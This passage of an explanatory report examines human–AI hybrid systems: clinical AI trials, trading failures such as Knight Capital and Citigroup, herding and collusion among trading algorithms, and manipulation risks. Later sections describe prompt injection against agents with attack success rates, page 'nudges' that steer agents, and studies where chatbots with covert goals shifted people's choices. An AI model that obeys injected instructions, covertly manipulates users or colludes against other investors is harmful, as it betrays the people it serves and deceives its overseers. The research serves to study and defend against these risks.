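Other trials suggest that training and how doctors work with the AI can narrow the gap. Bentegeac and colleagues cite one by Everett and colleagues (2026), in which doctors scored 85% and 82% under two collaborative procedures and 75% with conventional resources, while the AI alone scored 90%. In another, by Qazi and colleagues (2026), doctors in a lower-middle-income country who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. A later trial with GPT-4 also found a modest improvement when doctors received patient information in stages,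 according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

Less experienced doctors may gain the most from AI advice and also be the most easily misled by it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped the less experienced doctors but not the specialists, and biased lists removed much of the gain. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment also followed wrong suggestions most often. Experience made no clear difference in the kidney trial or the heart-sound study, but both were too small to rule one out.

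Bentegeac and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-5 should replace kidney specialists. A written case presents selected facts about a single diagnosis, while a real patient's record is scattered and full of irrelevant information. They cite a 2026 review by Chen and colleagues in which language models outperformed people in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians experienced. Many of those comparisons probably involved older models, so the review is a poor guide to what current ones can do, but it is still a reason to expect a smaller lead in a hospital than on written cases.

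### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence in favour of clinical hybrids comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

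Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and they succeeded. They did not show that it was better on this measure, despite AusDoc's headline, because the confidence interval includes no difference and a small increase.

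Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do than those without it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher sensitivity did not come from raising more false alarms.

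Sensitivity rose with AI, but later diagnoses fell by much less than the number of extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers than standard screening (338 versus 262), while only about 11 fewer interval cancers were diagnosed before the next round (82 versus 93). Standard screening would probably have caught some of the other 65 in a later round, and finding these early may have helped the women. Others might never have caused harm. The results so far cannot show how many belong to each group.

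MASAI compared the hybrid with people, so it shows augmentation. Nobody let the AI read mammograms alone, and the trial therefore cannot show complementarity.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during a visit. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes an officer who listened to an infant's heart and heard the whooshing sound of a possible defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She credits the tool and says she would have missed the defect on any other day and sent the child home.

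*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda decided when the AI should give advice. In an early version, officers had to click a button to ask for it, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered checking each plan when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. In the final version, the check runs whenever an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means the AI found no problem, a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may read or ignore, and a red alert interrupts the visit until the officer acknowledges it.

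Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits by officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that about a third of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error, so there were many mistakes to catch. The result is less reliable because the researchers work for Penda, OpenAI and the county government, and because the reviewers judged care from written notes, so better notes could have looked like better care.

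A randomised trial at the same clinics tested whether patients recovered better when clinical officers had the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 officers to work with or without it in 2025 and analysed 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the AI, with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers again judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI.

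These results are compatible. If half of all visits contain a treatment error but only about 2% of treatments fail, most errors do no visible harm within two weeks. Preventing some of them would then change the failure rate only slightly, and the trial was too small to detect a modest change.

Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 918 to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Since so few alerts were bad, officers in most of these cases must have disregarded good advice at least in part, as the kidney specialists did with GPT-5.

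### Why the results differ

The experiments with wrong advice and the trials in Sweden and Kenya measured different things. Schlicker and colleagues made the AI fail and watched how people responded. Nobody did this in MASAI, where the AI presumably worked normally throughout, so the trial's good results do not show that Swedish radiologists would notice a failure. A hospital could get the benefits seen in MASAI for years and still be as unprepared for a failure as the physicians in the heart-sound study.

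The division of work also matters. In the heart-sound study, the AI and the physician answered the same question, and the AI's answer could replace the physician's. In MASAI, the AI's score mainly determined which mammograms needed a second radiologist, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A wrong high score mainly led to an unnecessary second reading. A wrong low score was more dangerous because it removed a reader who might have seen the cancer, and it might also have reassured the remaining radiologist.

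Penda's officers recorded a decision before getting advice, as did the physicians who answered first, so timing alone does not explain why the officers did better with AI. The content of the advice may partly explain it. The heart-sound AI gave a one-word verdict, which physicians could check only by listening again to a sound they were already unsure about. Penda's red alerts came with a reason and a suggested action. Shi and colleagues found that reasons can mislead people too, but an officer can check in seconds whether a record lacks a temperature reading.

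### Moving from approval to sampling in Utah

A pilot in Utah is moving in stages from a human in the loop to an autonomous agent. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments from a short list of topical products without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From the 101st patient, the AI is an autonomous agent as the term is used here, because a physician reviews its decisions only after it has made them. After the 500th patient, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

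How much this review can reveal depends on the number of cases and on the reviewer. If a share e of prescriptions are wrong and the physician recognises a share r of the wrong ones, the chance of finding at least one error in n cases is

1 − (1 − er)^n.

If a perfect reviewer (r = 1) finds no errors in 100 prescriptions, the error rate is at most about 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the limit is about 0.6%. If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors, both limits double. Even a perfect reviewer has only a 10% chance of seeing a mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 among the first 100 patients, and a 39% chance among the first 500.

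Weekly samples are better at detecting a general decline. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the AI normally gets 10% wrong. An alarm set to go off at six or more errors would do so by mistake in about 1% of weeks. If the error rate jumped to 40%, as it did after the first ten heart sounds, the alarm would go off in about 87% of weeks. These figures assume that the physician recognises every error, which is easier if they write down their own choice before seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues also recommend that hospitals and developers watch for malfunctions across many patients, because a doctor under time pressure sees only one case at a time.

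A sample of this size would miss most rare mistakes. It would take about 35 weeks to have an even chance of including an error that affects one patient in 1,000. If the sample covered a tenth of all prescriptions, only about one in ten of the patients who received such an error would have their prescription checked. Review after the fact also cannot stop the first dose. This matters less for an acne cream than for a heart drug, so acne is a sensible place to start.

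Some errors can go unnoticed no matter how many individual cases doctors review. If a patient does not mention a pregnancy, the physician who reads the same record as the AI will not learn of it either. Checking prescriptions one at a time also would not reveal that the AI always chose the more expensive of two suitable creams.

### Which clinical errors remain

Hybrids have done best at reducing oversights, which a clinician can confirm once somebody points them out. At Penda, errors in taking a patient's history fell by 32%, about twice as much as diagnostic errors. A radiologist can likewise confirm a missed tumour by looking again at the place the AI has marked.

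AI alerts have done less to change established habits. Doctors in many places give antibiotics for fevers that don't need them. In the randomised trial at Penda, feverish patients received the right antibiotic treatment, including none where none was needed, in 42% of cases with AI and 46% without, a difference that could be due to chance. An alert can flag an unnecessary prescription, but the officer may already suspect that it is unnecessary and prescribe it anyway. Other habits seem to respond to feedback. During the earlier study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers were learning to avoid the mistakes. Research on colonoscopy, however, has raised the concern that AI weakens unaided skill.

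Clinicians most often pass on an AI's error when its answer is definite and their own evidence is ambiguous, such as a faint murmur or a borderline mammogram. They may also miss errors that the AI does not flag. A green tick beside a wrong diagnosis gives the clinical officer a reason to stop looking for the right one, and neither study at Penda measured how often that happened.

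## Does human judgement steady automated trading or unsettle it?

Human judgement can steady automated trading or unsettle it, depending on when people apply it. A model that used stock analysts' forecasts was more accurate than one that ignored them, and it avoided many very large errors. Correcting a fast algorithm while it trades is much harder, because losses can build up before people understand the problem. Limits set in advance are safer because they take effect without anyone having to react.

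Trading is hard to oversee because an algorithm can send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one alert. Other traders can profit from the algorithm's mistakes, and may try to cause them. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a simulation in which a trading program controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. The program learned to manipulate a rival that traded on sentiment, which raised the program's profit by about 50%. Traders also react to each other's prices, so one mistaken sale can lead to others. A firm usually can't cancel a completed trade, and can only make the opposite one at the current market price.

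On many trading desks, an algorithm places the orders while a person watches and can stop it. This arrangement falls between an autonomous agent and a centaur, such as a fund manager who consults a model before picking trades. It is a hybrid only if the person can act in time to affect the outcome.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

In August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the fault in Knight's router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. That summer Knight added new code to the router, which reused an on-off setting that had once activated an old function, Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight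 servers, but on the eighth the setting still turned on Power Peg. The function had originally stopped once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005, however, Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and never retested the rest, so the eighth server kept sending orders.

The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raise an alarm or keep up with the volume of trades. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

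On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader checked the total, but a data feed had failed and the program had used a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

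A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

Automatic controls stopped $255 billion of the basket, and the other $189 billion went to an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. Further controls suspended most of that. The trader noticed the error after seeing that the desk's position was $800 million short (a bet on falling prices) when it should have been more than $1 billion long. By the time the trader managed to cancel the orders, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. Meanwhile, an index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4%. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it another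 £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024).

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake | Technician missed one of eight servers | Trader typed a number in the wrong field |
| Warnings | 97 emails | 711 messages in one pop-up |
| Automatic controls | None that stopped the router | Stopped $255 billion, then suspended $163 billion |
| Duration | About 45 minutes | About 14 minutes |
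| Unwanted trades | Net purchases of $3.5 billion and net sales of $3.15 billion | Sales of $1.4 billion |
| Loss | More than $460 million | $48 million |

People made the first mistake at both Knight and Citigroup, but only Citigroup's trader gave an instruction to trade. Knight's failure was one of machine autonomy, because its router generated millions of orders that no customer or trader had asked for. A program that compared the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have detected the fault. That check would not have helped Citigroup, where the system executed the trader's mistaken instruction as entered, and only a test of whether the instruction was plausible could have caught the error.

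Human intervention also had opposite effects at the two firms. Citigroup's trader made a useful correction by cancelling the orders, but two monitoring teams failed to help. One did not pass on the alerts and was phoning other desks to find out why the market had fallen. The other emailed 20 minutes after the cancellation. At Knight, the attempted correction made things worse because staff had to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading.

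Neither system was an AI that might have pursued an unauthorised goal, so the two cases are evidence about error correction only.

### Limits that do not need a person to react

If an algorithm builds up unwanted positions at rate v, and a person takes time t to stop it, the firm is left with positions worth vt. If the system blocks new orders once positions reach a limit L, the firm is left with about L, however long the person takes.

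Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a supervisor who stopped the router after a minute would still have left the firm with about $150 million in these positions. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where they accumulated, but had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. At the same average rate, a connected limit would have taken effect in about a second.

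Citigroup's New York desk had a similar control, which cancelled any basket worth more than $4 billion. The desk that made the error had no such limit, and the FCA concluded that one would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added the limit eleven days after the incident.

People still have to keep these limits up to date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. During the incident, the control suspended only eight orders.

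Exchanges apply the same idea to the whole market. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close. It halts again for the same time at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The 15-minute halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the session. The 7% rule triggered all the halts in March 2020. People choose these thresholds in advance, and the halts give them time to find out what has happened before trading resumes.

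A market-wide halt can miss many errors at a single firm. The 4% fall during the Citigroup incident would not have triggered the American rule. Knight's purchases and sales nearly balanced, so they would have moved a market-wide index much less than they moved individual shares. Exchanges therefore also pause trading in single shares whose prices move too fast. Halts can also do harm, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins.

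### Stock analysts and an AI analyst

People have more to contribute when they have time to think. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict share prices 12 months ahead from company reports, economic data and other public information. They compared its predictions with more than 1.1 million forecasts that 11,890 analysts made between 2001 and 2018.

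Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?*, which summarises the published results, reports that the model was more accurate than the analyst in 54.5% of cases. When the researchers added the analysts' forecasts to the model's inputs, the combined model beat the original in 54.8% of cases. Both leads are small, and the percentages measure how often one forecast beat another, not by how much.

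The effect on extreme errors was larger. In a 2022 draft, Cao and colleagues defined these as errors bigger than 90% of analysts' errors on the same company over the previous three years. In the published study, 9.3% of the analysts' forecasts and 7.8% of the original model's had extreme errors. The combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the original model's. The draft's figures were 76% and 32%, so the benefit depends on the details of the model and data.

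If the 90% and 40% figures refer to the same set of forecasts, the combined model repeated the AI's extreme errors in about 4.7% of cases and the analysts' in only about 0.9%. The analyst had therefore avoided an extreme error in at least four-fifths of the cases where the combined model repeated one by the AI. In those cases, the combined model gave too little weight to the analysts' useful information.

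Analysts did best where public data were a poor guide, as with small or financially distressed companies and those whose value lay in intangible assets like patents. Clear and plentiful public information favoured the AI. Part of its advantage came from lacking the analysts' predictable biases. In the draft, correcting analysts' forecasts for these biases closed about 69% of the gap between them and the AI. Analysts were still much better at predicting company earnings, beating the AI 69.2% of the time.

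The combined model is a collective intelligence system in which a program makes the final forecast, so its success does not show that an analyst given the AI's forecast would do equally well. The closest evidence is that analysts improved relative to the AI after brokers gained access to new data that need machine learning to interpret, such as satellite images of shops' car parks. The improvement was mainly at brokers that had hired people with AI skills.

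Language models could improve or worsen such combinations. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that most of the models it tested predicted prices in an experimental market more accurately than human traders did. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites evidence that models copy analysts' ratings when the ratings appear in their prompts. A firm that adds an analyst's opinion to the prompt may therefore mistake a copy of that opinion for independent confirmation. The firm can avoid this problem by keeping the two forecasts separate and weighting them afterwards, as in Bridgewater's blend of AI forecasts and market prices.

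### What happens when investors can override an algorithm

Traders often sell investments that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a habit economists call the disposition effect. *Human vs. Machine*, a study of professional day-traders on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange, found a substantial disposition effect among people and almost none among algorithms. The habit harmed trading performance.

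An algorithm avoids the habit only if its owner leaves it alone, and investors like to be able to intervene. *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023) reports an experiment in which few participants adopted a trading algorithm, but more did so when they could override it. Adoption depended mainly on how participants' own trading results compared with the algorithm's. The option to override may therefore persuade some people to use an algorithm they would otherwise reject.

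Investors who use robo-advisers (programs that recommend or make investments) for peer-to-peer lending tend to change how much they rely on them after seeing recent results, and these changes often reduce their returns. A few weeks of results are weak evidence of whether an investment method works, so many of these changes are probably reactions to luck.

Even a few vetoes could bring back the disposition effect. Suppose an algorithm sells 20% of the shares that have gained and 20% of those that have lost. The disposition effect, measured as the first percentage minus the second, is zero. If the investor then blocks half of the sales at a loss and none of those at a gain, the percentages become 20% and 10%, and the account has a disposition effect of 10 percentage points.

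Whether this happens in practice is still unknown. The Copenhagen study compared people with algorithms, but it didn't compare algorithms with and without human overrides. Brokers could find out by recording every trade an algorithm proposed and comparing how often clients vetoed sales at a gain and at a loss. They could also track what happened after each veto, since some vetoes are useful corrections. For example, a client may know that they will soon need the money, which is information the algorithm doesn't have.

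### Herding among language models

Herding, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the market, can lead many traders to make the same mistake, which can do more damage than one trader making it alone. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, used language models to repeat an experiment first run with 32 financial professionals.

The traders deal in an asset that starts at a price of 50. If there is news, its true value becomes either 0 or 100, and each informed trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They also see what earlier traders did. In one setup, everyone knows there is news. In the other, the chance of news is 15%, and the market maker who sets the price does not know whether there has been any. The results below are from the 2026 version of the study by Hansen and Lee.

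| Chance of news | Traders | Followed their own signal | Herded | Traded against the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Professionals | 45.7% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| 100% | Language models | 61.0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| 15% | Professionals | 50.9% | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| 15% | Language models | 97.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | Language models told to maximise profit | 18.7% | 47.4% | 6.6% |

The models herded less than professionals, but partly because they failed to learn from other traders. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7, a model from Anthropic, calculated that a bad signal would make the asset worth 30, so it would sell. But each earlier purchase suggested that a trader had seen a good signal, which multiplies the odds of the high value by 0.7/0.3. A sale or a bad signal divides the odds by the same ratio. Four purchases, one sale and one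 bad signal therefore leave odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which makes the asset worth about 84. Hansen and Lee get 83 after allowing for a few uninformed traders. Both values are above the price of 62, so Claude should have bought.

Guidance on maximising profit corrected this mistake and made the models herd in almost half their decisions. It also raised their average payoff from 3.8 to about 15 in the experiment's currency. A bank would have good reason to give its models similar guidance, so the zero in the table poorly predicts how banks' models would behave. The models are also old, and newer ones might take other traders' information into account without being told to.

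Less herding does not guarantee more varied trading. The experiment gave each trader a separate signal, but real models may read the same news and draw the same conclusion, which would extend the problem of information overlap to a whole market. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, most models kept prices closer to the asset's underlying value than people do and produced smaller bubbles, but their portfolios were also more similar. Other simulations have produced bubbles and correlated trading, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* concludes that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

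### How algorithms learn to collude

Trading algorithms can also learn to limit competition without being told to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) showed this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using simulated markets where several algorithms received information about an asset's value.

Two traders can earn more if both hold back than if they compete. Suppose both know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by $8, and each makes $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by $6 and each makes $18,000. But either could then cheat by buying 4,500, making $20,250 and leaving the other with $13,500, so restraint lasts only if something discourages cheating. Restraint also harms other investors, because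 the price reflects less of what the two traders know.

Dou and colleagues used Q-learning, a method in which an algorithm keeps an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation. After every trade it updates the estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α sets how quickly the algorithm learns and ρ sets how much weight it gives future profit. The algorithm usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. The algorithms could not communicate and had no information about who their competitors were.

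The algorithms reached collusive profits in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, prices revealed how aggressively the algorithms had traded. They learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and aggressively after a large one. In the example, cheating would raise the price by $7.50 instead of $6, and a round of aggressive trading would follow. The threat of lower profits made restraint worthwhile.

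When random trading made prices too noisy for this, the algorithms still colluded, but because of a learning error. If an aggressive strategy had a run of bad luck, the algorithm underestimated its value, stopped using it and so never corrected the estimate. It kept using strategies that had been lucky until their estimates fell to a realistic level. Over time this removed too many aggressive strategies. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

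Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues say there was none. This is a fair objection to the word, and it matters for deciding whether anyone has broken the law, but the harm to other investors remains. Dou and colleagues point out that authorities currently look for communication or shared intent, so they could miss the same harm when algorithms cause it. A stronger reason for doubt is that the results come from simple algorithms in a simulated market, and real firms may use different methods.

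A person supervising one of these algorithms would have little reason to stop it, because it would be making money, taking moderate positions and staying within its limits. It would also be keeping to the goal its owner gave it, so the firm would find nothing wrong if it tested for goal stability. Only someone who could compare several firms' trading, such as a regulator, would be able to see the problem.

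### Which failures machines reduce and which they add

Machines are best at reducing failures that come from impatience or reluctance to accept a loss. Morningstar describes research by Chen and Ren on mutual funds that use AI to choose shares. These funds avoided the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning shares too early and hold losing ones too long. They replaced 31% of their holdings, compared with 72% at funds run by people. They did better than the human-run funds, largely because they spent less on trading, but did not beat the market.

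Language models can also inherit human habits. When Hansen and Lee used green for good news and red for bad, the models followed their signals 98.5% of the time. With the colours reversed, this fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions the models bought on bad news and sold on good. Chinese stock exchanges show rising prices in red, so a seemingly harmless change of display could affect how the models trade.

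Slips and neglected settings become more dangerous when a machine acts on them. A broker who took Citigroup's order by telephone would probably have asked whether the trader meant to sell $444 billion of shares. Automation replaced that conversation with a list of warnings that the trader could dismiss with one click.

The newest risk is that many firms' algorithms fail together. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that markets can produce sensible prices even when traders are naive, provided their errors are independent. Algorithms trained on similar data, or built on the same model, may make the same errors. The type of AI also matters. In *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), simulated investors had to decide whether to withdraw money from a fund that might fail. Q-learning investors withdrew too much, which made the fund more fragile, while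 language models held more varied beliefs and were harder to predict.

Having a person watch each algorithm might not reveal that many of them were about to sell at once. Researchers can already measure herding and how similar traders' positions are, but none of the research reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* had applied these measures to AI agents trading in live markets.

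## Is a hybrid harder to manipulate than an autonomous agent?

Requiring a person to approve an AI's actions gives a manipulator another obstacle, but also another target. This approval helps most when the AI is easy to trick and the person can check its work against a source the manipulator has not tampered with. It helps least when the AI itself is steering the person's decision, because AI systems changed a large share of people's choices in recent experiments.

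Suppose someone wants the clinic to approve a prescription it should refuse. They could forge a note in the patient's record, which the AI reads. They could tamper with the AI so that its advice favours the drug. They could change what the pharmacist believes about the AI, for instance by inflating its reported accuracy. Or they could exploit the rule that combines the two judgements. If the pharmacist sees only the cases where the AI is unsure, a confident wrong answer goes through without the pharmacist's review.

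| Target | Autonomous agent | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Data the AI reads | A successful trick leads straight to an action | The person can stop the action, unless they rely on the same false data |
| The AI's advice | The AI does not need to persuade anyone | The AI can talk the person into a wrong decision |
| Beliefs about the AI | These matter mainly when people decide what to delegate | Too much trust lets bad advice through, and too little blocks good advice |
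| The combining rule | There is no human judgement to combine | Cases can bypass the person, and false participants can swing a vote |

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that an attack that fools the model is "only halfway successful" if a person still decides whether to act on the result. They say the person's trust then becomes a target, because people check a system less closely after it has done well and may abandon it after a few obvious errors. They judged that only nine of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI from 2021 to 2025 dealt meaningfully with human factors, though they may have missed some because they narrowed the list with automatic filters before reading.

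### Hidden instructions in what an agent reads

The best-measured attack on autonomous agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that an AI will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping that the AI will obey them as if they came from its user. Language models are vulnerable because they receive both their instructions and the material they read as text. Anthropic notes that agents that browse the web are especially exposed, because any page, document or advertisement could carry instructions and the agent can click buttons, fill in forms and download files.

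Attack success rates have fallen quickly, but they vary a lot with the setting and the number of attempts. The figures below come from developers' tests of Anthropic's Claude models, as reported by VentureBeat, The Decoder and Digital Applied (2026). Gray Swan is a security firm that runs a general test of prompt injection.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
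| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.8% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, with attackers who adapt | 200 | 0.41% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets online, attacks could still succeed in as many as 2.3% of cases, with 95% confidence. But real attackers choose their targets and learn from failure, so any test set soon stops being a random sample of the attacks an agent faces.

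In the February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would almost always produce a success. Attacks must therefore have failed in some scenarios however often the attacker tried, and succeeded within a few attempts in others. A single success rate is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that anybody can approach repeatedly.

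How well OpenAI's models resist manipulation also depends on the setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through chat, but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

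Ordinary features of a page can also sway an agent too easily. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave AI agents a game that other researchers had already run with people. Players choose a basket of prizes and spend points to see what each basket contains. In some rounds, a message at the start recommends a basket picked at random and reveals one of its best features. People took the recommended basket 37% of the time, while the eight models took it 62% to 99% of the time. People earned about as many points with the recommendation as without it, whereas every model earned significantly fewer points than people did.

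Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may not be as suggestible. The result did not hold for every nudge. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, two of the models accepted it less often than people did.

A person who reviews an AI agent's purchases might not notice that a product page had steered the agent. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* describes research by Ethayarajh and Frey on "mecha-nudges", changes in how a page presents choices that influence AI agents without making the page worse for people. A reviewer who opened the page would see a normal product listing. To catch the steering, they would have to compare the agent's choice with the alternatives it passed over.

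### How far an AI can move a person

People who review an AI's work can resist a manipulator only if they can resist the AI when it has the wrong goal. Three randomised studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether people can do this by giving a chatbot a goal hidden from users.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical choices about purchases or personal conflicts. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three AI assistants and rated them again. One assistant tried to help, one secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and one had the same hidden aim plus established psychological tactics.

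In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the covertly manipulative assistant and 12.8% with the helpful one. The study's abstract and results section give different figures for purchases, but both put the rate above 60% with the manipulative assistant, with a gap of either 26 or 33 percentage points between the two assistants. The psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched.

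Few participants realised they were being manipulated. In the personal conflicts, 86.4% found the manipulative assistant helpful, compared with 87.1% for the helpful one. Only 8.1% mentioned signs of a hidden motive, although the researchers had not asked about one directly. For purchases, 13.2% mentioned such signs, rising to 28.9% when the assistant had used the tactics. The tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

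A much larger Google DeepMind project reached a similar conclusion about tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of shifting their opinion in one direction, and others read cards that also favoured one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques in one version of the experiment, and in another gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

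On policy and investments, talking to the model changed more opinions than reading the cards did. It also made people more willing to sign a petition or put part of their bonus into the investment. The health results were mixed. The model changed more minds when the researchers had told it to manipulate people, but without that instruction it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

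In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when the researchers asked for such cues, compared with 8.8% when they did not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced. A filter for manipulative language would therefore be a poor way to detect whether an AI was steering its user. Akbulut and colleagues measured all influence, including through sound arguments, so their results do not show how much of it was manipulation in a strict sense.

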